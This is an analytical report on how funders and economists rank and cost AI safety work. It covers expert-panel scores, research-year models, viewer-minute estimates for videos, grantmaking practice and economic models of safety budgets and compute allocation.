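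Each project also gets a single score that covers all settings. A free hub could help a hospital with two IT staff a great deal and a laboratory with a large security team hardly at all. Confidential computing can protect secret weights from theft, but this doesn't help a developer that publishes its weights. The effort required also depends on who undertakes the project. A government can adopt a deterrence strategy, while a foundation can only pay people to study one or argue for it. Gekker and colleagues allow for such differences when they describe individual projects, recommending, for example, that analysts take models of how AI agents might attack their hosts and adapt them separately for laboratories, businesses and government agencies. But the scores don't reflect these differences, so a bank and a laboratory would see the same ranking.

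Some of the researchers work for companies that could profit from the results. One is Irregular, which sells audits and red-teaming (simulated attacks to find weaknesses) to laboratories and governments. Protocols for security audits and specifications for red-teaming had the second and third highest scores for cost-effectiveness. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the recommendations include rules for managing agents.

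The researchers disclosed these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check whether they had influenced the method or the recommendations. The panels supplied the importance and effort ratings, so the researchers could not simply choose which projects ranked highest. They did influence which projects went on the first list, which existing efforts counted and how the ratings were remapped.

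The published list of the ten most cost-effective projects omits the audit protocols, which came second for cost-effectiveness with a score of 1.74. They also came eighth for importance, making them the only project in the top ten by both scores. To avoid listing them twice, the researchers kept them in the importance list and gave their place in the cost-effectiveness list to background checks for laboratory staff, which had come eleventh. A funder who read only the cost-effectiveness list would therefore miss the audit protocols.

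### What $10 million could achieve

A panel can also judge whether a given amount of money would bring progress. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists about 105 areas of technical research. Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area on a scale from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

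| Rank | Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, and understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
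| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 23 | Confidential computing | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |

The survey collected 546 assessments, about five per area. Forecasting would have come third if one of the three people who rated its importance had answered 4 instead of 5. The sixth-ranked area, detecting hidden abilities in models, has a firmer position because 16 people rated it and largely agreed.

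The areas also had different raters. O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to rate only areas they knew, and first invited lead authors whose papers they had used as examples of each area. The ranking therefore compares, say, hardware specialists' views of hardware security with evaluation specialists' views of evaluations. If one group is more enthusiastic about its own field, that field will rank higher. The researchers could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. They were encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, but people asked about their own field will probably find something in it worth funding.

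Average scores can hide opposing views. Twelve people rated research on AI systems designed so that their safety can be verified, giving it an average of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability. The variances were 2.63 and 2.97, compared with 0.38 and 0.20 for research on detecting hidden abilities. A funder willing to accept a high chance of failure might prefer research with a moderate average that divides the panel to research that everyone rates as moderate.

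Another 29 areas have no rank because fewer than three people rated them on one or both questions. They include every area the survey listed under fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as robots and other systems that are not language models. A bank worried about discriminatory lending, or a hospital worried about patient records, would find nothing in the ranking about its main problem. The lack of a rank does not mean that the experts thought an area unimportant.

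Specifying how much money is available makes the tractability question much clearer, but it ties the ranking to that sum. Respondents rated access control, which limits who can reach a model and how, 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability. They rated supply-chain security 4.57 and 3.00. O'Brien and colleagues concluded that such areas need larger programmes lasting several years. The same experts might therefore rank them much higher for a government with $500 million to spend than for a foundation with $10 million, especially because returns diminish in the areas that suit small grants.

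The answers also date from December 2024 to March 2025. The effect of another $10 million depends on what others have funded since then and which problems newer models have introduced.

### How the scale exaggerates or hides differences

Both panels considered confidential computing important (averaging 4.36 and 4.57 on their original scales) and difficult. Yet its score is 74% of the top score in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues and about 1% in the ranking by Gekker and colleagues. The panels answered different questions, one about research and the other about developing systems ready for use, but the scoring formulas probably explain most of the gap.

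One formula multiplies two ratings between 1 and 5, so no area can score more than 25 times as high as another, and the best of the 76 ranked areas scored 4.6 times as high as the worst. A second formula divides a stretched importance score by an effort score that was probably also stretched, and it scores the resource hub more than 100 times as high as confidential computing. Neither ratio measures harm averted per dollar. A funder who allocated money in proportion to the scores would spread it almost evenly under the first formula and put most of it into a few small projects under the second, even if the experts' opinions were identical.

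Scores on such scales are more useful for sorting measures into rough groups than for comparing their cost-effectiveness. Both panels support the view that confidential computing is worth pursuing but cannot be finished quickly or cheaply. A funder can respond by seeking a partner with a larger budget, but cannot tell from either score whether a dollar spent on confidential computing prevents more harm than a dollar spent on monitoring AI agents.

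### Rankings of risks by sector

Some panels rank risks instead of measures, which at least helps estimate baseline risk and severity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds, the experts assessed 24 kinds of risk, the vulnerability of 14 sectors, and who was responsible for addressing each risk.

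The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors overall, but for different reasons:

| Sector | Risks to which experts rated it most vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Information | Disinformation and loss of privacy |
| Finance and insurance | Fraud, security weaknesses in AI systems and system failures |
| National security | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
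| Health care | Loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI |

Accommodation and food services, agriculture, manufacturing and the arts received lower ratings, typically 2 or 3 out of 5. These differences suggest that a bank should look first at measures against fraud and a hospital at measures that protect patient data, but not how much more either should pay. Health care's typical rating of 4 for loss of privacy doesn't mean it faces twice the harm of a sector rated 2.

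When the experts rated how vulnerable seven groups of people and organisations were, from developers to the general public, they reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. An analyst can therefore trust such a panel more on who is most exposed than on its ranking of the groups in the middle.

Who does the rating also matters. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks for severity, which only experts on each risk rated, but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most. The two questions differed, but the gap is a reason for caution about any survey in which specialists rate only their own subject.

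The experts also estimated the probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, with and without "pragmatic mitigations". With mitigations, their estimates fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive races between developers, relative reductions of about 44% and 58%.

Analysts should not use these estimates as relative effects for any actual measure. The experts were told only that organisations and governments would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts, so each had to imagine what those would be. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask which mitigations would work or how tractable each risk is, and they did not examine costs. If a panel thinks a risk would fall by 58% under an unspecified programme, that gives no reason to fund one part of the programme before another.

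Experts rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable, but the developers of general-purpose models and governments as the most responsible. One measure at a developer can protect every sector that uses its model. A bank that counts only its own avoided losses will therefore undervalue that measure, and so will a funder who relies on the bank's ranking.

### Popularity as a substitute for evidence

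When there are no estimates of a measure's effectiveness, the number of recommendations for it is a poor substitute. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) extracted 831 proposed measures from 13 documents by governments, standards bodies and research organisations. It classified 127 as testing and auditing, 125 as risk management, 9 as model alignment (training a model to follow human values and intentions) and 8 as staged deployment.

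The 831 entries include fourteen times as many proposals for risk management as for alignment, but this does not show that risk management is more valuable. The researchers caution that frequency need not reflect importance, and they did not assess effectiveness or cost. The totals also depend heavily on how finely two documents, one from the US standards institute and one from the British government, divide their advice, because together they supplied 373 of the entries.

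A list like this is more useful for finding gaps in the options a panel will rate. No scoring method can rank a missing option, and respondents to the survey of research areas suggested 16 directions that its designers had left out.

Panel organisers could ask experts for quantities instead of scores. For confidential computing, they could describe a laboratory and its existing security, then ask how likely a theft of its model weights is each year, what share of that risk the technology would remove, and how many years of engineers' time it would take. The answers would still be guesses, but a laboratory with better security could lower the probability of theft and keep the other estimates. When experts disagreed, a funder could see whether they differed on the likelihood of theft, the share of risk removed or the engineering time needed.

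## How funders estimate the value of AI safety grants

Expert panels rate broad areas of work, but a funder has to choose between specific programmes, each with its own budget. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, commissioned models to compare its own programmes and a few similar ones. The models are now dated, but they set out every step from money spent to benefit gained, so a reader can see which assumptions determine the result.

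### Research years

The models measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less. For example, an hour of a professor's time counts as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour of an engineer's or PhD student's time counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour.

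QARYs per participant = role × ability × ∫ (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI) dt

The modellers calculate the integral over the next 60 years with and without the programme, multiply the difference by the number of participants, and divide by the cost. Their simplest student example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates who graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and anyone who does would spend 58 years on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety.

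10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million

The full models add the other terms. The figures for professionals come from *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), and a companion model covers students.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
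| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Competition to detect hidden "trojan" behaviour in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Comparison: one talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
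| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social event scores about 6,000 times as high as the Atlas Fellowship. It reached about 350 people at roughly $15 each, and in the model it produces 150 extra years of safety research, or about five months per guest. All of that benefit depends on the assumption that the event slightly shifted what the guests worked on for years afterwards. A funder also could not get 29,000 research years by spending $1 million on socials, because a conference has a limited number of researchers. The modellers say that socials scale much less well than workshops.

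Assumptions about careers matter most for the student programmes. Without assumptions about who becomes a researcher, stipends and the student group are almost level, at 560 and 520 QARYs per $1 million. Adding the assumed career chances and the weights for each role raises stipends to 2,600 and lowers the student group to 470. Among the programmes for professionals, role weights widen the workshop's lead over the competition from less than twofold to more than ninefold, because the workshop attracts professors and the competition attracts engineers.

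Readers asked in the comments how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a subject ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, and then discounts the product slightly. If the scientist were only five times as able as average, cost-effectiveness would fall to about 85 QARYs per $1 million, below that of the student group. One reader could not find the tenfold ability assumption in the published code, where all the settings he checked were equal to one. Another asked which inputs came from data and which from the Center's own views. The modellers described most of the student inputs as first guesses and had not discussed the Atlas figures with Atlas's main organisers.

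The time discount is a matter of opinion too. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time, roughly when a third-year undergraduate would finish a PhD. Somebody who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year, because later models will be better to study, would value a year now at only 0.23 of a year then. The same student's value differs by a factor of 26 between the two views, which is enough to change how student and professional programmes rank against each other.

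A QARY also measures only research. It leaves out work by politicians, lobbyists and officials, so these models can't compare a workshop with a campaign for a new law.

### Viewer-minutes

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen of Manifund chose a different unit in 2025. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, they counted the minutes people spend watching each channel and weighted them:

adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

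An audience of average people has a weight of 1, and more influential viewers count for more. Fidelity is how well a video conveys its message compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. The last weight runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how much the rater agrees with the message.

They found that good channels produce 150 to 300 adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. A dollar spent on online advertising would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes, and a dollar spent paying people the average global wage to watch would buy 10. Much of this gap comes from the weights used to adjust the minutes. Miles's videos had an estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or 32 per dollar, which is four times the advertising figure. The weight of 12 assigned to his videos raises that to about 380. Abramovitch based this weight partly on an informal poll of about 50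 people, nearly all of whom he met at two San Francisco gatherings. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

The treatment of revenue also affects the ranking. Abramovitch subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from costs, which reduced the podcast Cognitive Revolution's cost from $750,000 to $250,000 and tripled its score. By this method, a channel that breaks even is infinitely cost-effective, even though a donation to it might change nothing. This helps explain why channels that earn money ranked highest. Abramovitch acknowledged that his figures measured average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness.

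The longest dispute was with Michaël Trazzi, whose channel The Inside View did badly in the ranking. In the comments on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, he supplied his own TikTok data, which raised his clips from 18 unadjusted viewer-minutes per dollar to 160, even with Abramovitch's figure for costs. He also put their overall weight at about 1 instead of 0.1. Together, the two changes raise the clips from about 2 adjusted minutes per dollar to about 160, which is in the range of the good channels. The new data corrected an error, but the higher weight is Trazzi's judgement of his own work, and it raises the estimate by about as much.

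Trazzi and Abramovitch also disagreed about cost. Trazzi counted the $8,000 for the four weeks he had worked under a grant, while Abramovitch counted $26,000 to include Trazzi's earlier unpaid weeks. Abramovitch's method is better for comparing channels, because under Trazzi's a creator could improve their score by working unpaid for a while.

Other critics objected to the unit. The commenter lucia pointed out that it measures consumption and proposed tracing the steps from watching a video to a reduction in risk. In a reply, *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, Trazzi suggested counting what viewers do. A video by the channel Siliconversations that urged people to email their representatives produced more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. A far more polished video by Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, as Trazzi understood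 it, led to many fewer emails. But counting emails would miss a student who watches a long interview and changes career three years later. Trazzi therefore recommended comparing videos only with others that serve the same purpose.

### What a common unit would require

One way to compare different outputs is to ask people how much of one they would trade for another. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods in units of one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. He kept 50 responses. The median respondent considered one such researcher worth the same as $125,000 given to a good grantmaker.

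According to commenters' calculations, the medians also implied that improving US government policy on AI by five percentage points was worth about as much as $8.1 million, 13 academics or 32.5 makers of good explanatory videos. One commenter called this extremely implausible, given the government's power over every leading American laboratory. Another replied that "five percentage points" was so poorly defined that any clarification would change the answers drastically.

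A commenter from MATS added that $100,000, the rounded value of a researcher, was four to five times the cost of adding one person to a cohort. This ratio may overstate the case for expanding MATS, because the survey asked about a typical graduate and an extra place may go to a weaker candidate. Others have also paid for much of the candidate's earlier training.

The survey's price of $125,000 per additional researcher allows a rough check of the video estimates. At that price, Miles's $1 million would have to produce eight additional researchers to break even. Abramovitch met three possible examples by asking around. The true number is probably higher, but some of these researchers might have entered the field anyway.

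To compare videos, research programmes and safeguards, a funder also needs to know how many viewer-minutes lead to one research year and how many research years avert one incident. Neither the research-year models nor the video estimate provides these numbers. The table below assumes that a good channel produces 200 adjusted minutes per dollar and that a million adjusted minutes lead to one research year. It uses the invented company's classifier, which costs $25,000 per incident averted.

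| Spending | Cost per research year | Cost per incident if 10 research years avert one | Cost per incident if 1,000 research years avert one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | $300 | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Video channel | $5,000 | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Student group | $7,100 | $71,000 | $7.1 million |
| Classifier | – | $25,000 | $25,000 |

The classifier moves from second place to first when research becomes less productive. The video channel's rank depends on the first conversion, from minutes to research years. The channel would match the workshop if 60,000 minutes equalled a research year, and would fall below the student group if a research year took more than about 1.4 million. A funder can avoid both guesses by comparing videos only with videos and workshops only with workshops, but then needs another way to divide the budget between the two.

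### Whether rough numbers should be public

In the forum discussion about a GiveWell for AI safety, Longview Philanthropy said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its methods differ from GiveWell's. Longview advises people who give more than $100,000 a year to the field. Michael Dickens had doubts about invented inputs but thought people should make more such estimates.

The best reason to publish these estimates is that outsiders can correct them. After Dickens modelled the value of a benchmark that tests how AI models treat animal welfare, someone who knew the project told him it had cost about $30,000, a tenth of what he had assumed, which would make it ten times as cost-effective. Trazzi's TikTok figures are another example. Private estimates contain such errors too, but outsiders can't find them. Abramovitch also published his spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own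 weights, as they can with GiveWell's.

The main argument against such estimates is that people use the number and forget the caveats. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* cites about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to promote a three-month programme for twenty new creators. That figure describes established channels, and most people who start a channel never reach a large audience. Creators who know that funders count minutes also have a reason to make longer videos or buy views.

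The estimates seem worth publishing for programmes of the same kind, as long as the raw counts are listed separately from the weights. Errors in watch time or cost are then easy to fix, and readers can see when a ranking depends on someone's opinion of an audience. The case for a single table comparing videos, research and policy is much weaker, because the table would rely on guessed conversions between them.

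### How funders choose now

Large funders rely more on judgement than on models like these. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn, asks a group of recommenders to assess applications. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* lists a main track for the fund's 2026 round, which in recent years has focused on AI, and new tracks for animal welfare, climate change and human self-enhancement. One recommender, Zvi (2025), wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked well beyond the required hours but still could not seriously investigate every promising application, and that "substantial reliance on heuristics was inevitable." He had struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support.

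Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. One of its staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that the organization expected to direct about $1 billion from its main partner, Good Ventures, to AI work in 2026. It had closed an open call for proposals so staff could spend more time looking for people to fill gaps. A colleague argues in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that grantmaking is not mainly about judging marginal applications. If so, ranking the applications a funder receives leaves out much of the value, because the best grant may be one nobody has applied for.

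Project Tailwind is Coefficient's attempt to find such grants. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, it offers founders of technical safety organisations up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation. The first stage lets Coefficient see what a team can do before estimating what a large grant would achieve.

Smaller schemes share the work of evaluation. Grantmaking.ai opened a $1 million round for grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and lets the public post reviews of projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. On Lightcone Commons, donors can defer to evaluators with good track records and split the cost of a project with others. Manifund's *Trace* collects data on AI safety grants from public sources into one database, which should help funders check how crowded a field is, although it will miss private grants.

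Staff time limits how carefully funders can evaluate grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that there were 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide and expected them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year in total, or at least $17 million each. An evaluation that costs $10,000 in staff time would add 0.05% to the cost of a $20 million grant, but it would cost twice as much as the smallest grants on grantmaking.ai. Detailed models therefore make most sense for large grants, or for a type of programme that a funder supports repeatedly.

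### Money that fits only some settings

Some grants come as credits for a single service instead of cash. The AI company Thinking Machines offered up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, its model-training service, for safety research on open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Credits suit a project that needs to retrain models, such as one that tries to strengthen defensive cybersecurity skills without strengthening offensive ones, but they are worth little to a team that needs to pay salaries. The same sum can therefore have very different value to two applicants with equally good ideas.

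Location can restrict funding even more. Since 2017, China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations has required a foreign foundation either to register an office with the police, backed by an approved Chinese body, or to work through an eligible Chinese partner that files each temporary activity. If a foundation has done neither, people and organisations in mainland China may not accept its money for activities there. Universities and scientific institutes can cooperate with foreign counterparts under separate rules, so independent groups are the hardest to fund.

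A ranking based only on the quality of the work would leave out this cost. Suppose a $100,000 project in China would avert twice as much harm as a $100,000 project in Britain, but getting the money to China takes $150,000 of legal and staff time. The Chinese project then averts 20% less harm per dollar. A funder that already has a registered office in China or a willing partner might pay only a small part of that overhead, and would then rank the Chinese project higher.

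### Funding tied to AI shares

A grant's estimated marginal value also depends on how much other money is coming. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Anthropic has since listed at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* had valued the same promise at $37.8 billion.

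KSL cites an estimate that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects roughly $40 billion, as reported by Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Both figures cover philanthropy as a whole, and AI safety will get only part of it. Nor will the money arrive at once. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that a shortage of grantmakers could delay much of the new spending for years. (80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient, which is hiring grantmakers.)

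If the money does come, the best opportunities will be fully funded and each further dollar will achieve less. Transformer reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, concluded that donations made before the wave are worth more than later ones. This gives small donors a reason to give early, particularly to groups that need time to hire before they can use a large grant.

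The money may also not arrive. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) includes the question of how likely the leading laboratories are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but would have guessed higher themselves. An 80% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut the founders' $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose wealth supports much of the field's existing funding, are also heavily exposed to AI, so existing and new donors could lose money at the same time.

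Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth far less in a world where AI had stalled. That holds if the crash comes from the technology disappointing. Chen gives the counterexample of a government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival's AI. The donors' shares would then collapse while AI development continued, and safety groups would lose their funding when they still needed it.

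## Economic models of how much to spend and where

The estimates funders use compare programmes with each other, so they can't show how much AI safety should receive in total. Economists have studied this question, and several narrower ones, with models that use explicit assumptions where data are missing. These models show what follows from the assumptions and which ones change the answer, but not whether the assumptions are correct.

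### A total budget from the value of a life

American regulators generally value preventing one expected death at about $10 million, a figure economists call the value of a statistical life. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than the country's annual GDP per head of about $85,000. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses this comparison to estimate a budget for AI safety. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

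In his model, society chooses what share of its income to spend on reducing a one-time risk of extinction from AI. The best share is the one at which the last dollar does as much good as it would if people consumed it:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ is the risk, v is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With what Jones considers cautious values (0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for v), the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

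Nobody has data on η, so Jones assumes a curve that links spending to risk. In slightly different notation, it is

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^g]

where δ₀ is the initial risk, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and g is total spending in years of GDP. The last parameter, ξ, is the share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would eliminate. In the baseline, the initial risk is 1%, φ and ξ are both 50%, and the danger arrives after ten years. The model then recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

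| Change from the baseline | Recommended spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year of GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year of GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the recommended budget because society needs less of it, so a large budget doesn't show that the available measures are effective. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. For scale, Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year.

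The baseline result seems inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch is probably because the fall in risk is calculated from ten years of spending, but the cost from only one year of lost consumption.

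If the cost also covers ten years, the best level of spending in Jones's baseline is zero, because the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The best level is about 8% of GDP a year at a risk of 5%, one of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. A very large budget could therefore still be right, but only if the risk is higher or the spending more effective than in Jones's baseline.

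Willingness to pay for safety also does not show that anyone can provide it at that price. A family might pay $100,000 to cure a disease that no drug can treat. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid existential risk, even using the low risk estimates they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But they compare risky AI with a world where this spending guarantees a good outcome, so their result is the most a planner would pay for certainty. It gives no evidence about how much achieving that certainty would cost.

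Jones's curve allows for spending that achieves little, but not for spending that does harm, such as safety research that also helps developers build dangerous models sooner. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people, without examining whether it would have a reason to.

The curve treats all safety spending, from a bank's classifier to a fellowship for students, as one product. Even if the 1.8% figure were correct, a government or other funder would still need an estimate for each measure to decide what to buy, and it could waste most of the money by spending it in the wrong order.

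### Taking computing power from customers or from research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a choice that a single laboratory could make. A laboratory that wants more computing power for safety research can take it from its customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, works out which option reduces risk more for each unit of service that customers lose.

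The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. At any moment, the danger of losing control of AI is

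hazard = (danger from the current model + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard. Safety research increases knowledge, which lowers the hazard at every later stage.

Moving computing power to safety work slows progress if it comes from capability research, but not if it comes from customers. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. It also means more months of exposure at each stage, but in Gan's baseline the benefit of the extra time is larger, so a unit of safety computing removes 25% more hazard when it comes from research than when it comes from customers.

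The delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release when the takeoff ends. The harm from the second wait depends on how much of that computing power customers could use. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of computing power into safety research once safety research has 14.8% and customers have 35.2%.

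| Source of the extra point | Cumulative hazard removed | Customer services lost (index) | Hazard removed per unit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use 95% of computing power after the takeoff | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers can use only 45% | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The laboratory should take the extra percentage point from customers if they can use more than 63.5% of all computing power after the takeoff, and from capability research if they can use less. At exactly 63.5%, the two sources are equally good.

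The threshold varies by laboratory. If capability research takes more than 64% of computing power, trimming it causes so little delay that it is the better source of extra computing power, however much customers can use later. If research takes less than 42%, taking the computing power from customers is always better. Gan cites an estimate that OpenAI put about half of its 2025 computing spending into research and development. He also calculates from Anthropic's stock market filing that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64%. If the share is above 64%, Anthropic should take the extra computing power from capability research, while OpenAI's better source would still depend on how much customers could use later.

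Which source is cheaper also depends on the amount of safety computing. The main results limit customers' losses to 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff. If the limit is three times as high, research becomes the cheaper source in every case, because customers have so little computing left that each further cut hurts them more. The threshold is just as sensitive to how quickly extra service loses value to customers. It falls to 42.9% under one plausible assumption and rises above 100% under another, so a laboratory would need to study its own customers before applying Gan's answer.

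### One effect on three scales

Gan's main calculation assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He repeats the calculation with 25%. Both figures are judgements about a hypothetical scenario. At the 11.5% limit, a constant safety share paid for by customers lowers the probability from 75% to 57.7%. Putting more than a third of computing power into safety at the start and reducing the share later lowers it to 51.0% at the same cost to customers.

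With an initial probability of 25%, the better schedule lowers it to 13.8%. Whether the measure works equally well in the two cases depends on the scale. Cumulative hazard, H, follows from the probability of catastrophe, p:

H = −ln(1 − p)

| | Initial probability 75% | Initial probability 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the better schedule | 51.0% | 13.8% |
| Fall in percentage points | 24.0 | 11.2 |
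| Fall as a share of the initial probability | 32% | 45% |
| Cumulative hazard, before and after | 1.386 and 0.714 | 0.288 and 0.148 |
| Fall in cumulative hazard | 48.5% | 48.5% |

The measure halves the hazard in both cases. In the riskier case, it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than twice as many percentage points, but by a smaller share of the initial probability. The results differ by scale because a catastrophe can happen only once. When the hazard is high, preventing one catastrophe often leaves time for another, so halving the hazard removes less than half of the probability.

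An analyst who used only the first case to predict the second, where the risk starts at 25%, would get three different answers depending on how they expressed the reduction. Subtracting 24 percentage points leaves a 1% risk. Reducing the risk by 32% leaves 17%. Cutting the hazard by 48.5% leaves 13.8%, which is the model's figure.

This does not show that safety computing has the same effect on hazard in the real world. When Gan changed the initial probability, he multiplied the hazard at every stage by the same number and left the productivity of safety research unchanged. The equal effect is an assumption, much like health economists' assumption that a drug halves the risk of a heart attack in every country. Gan's assumption would fail if, for example, the higher-risk world were dangerous because people learned less from its safety research.

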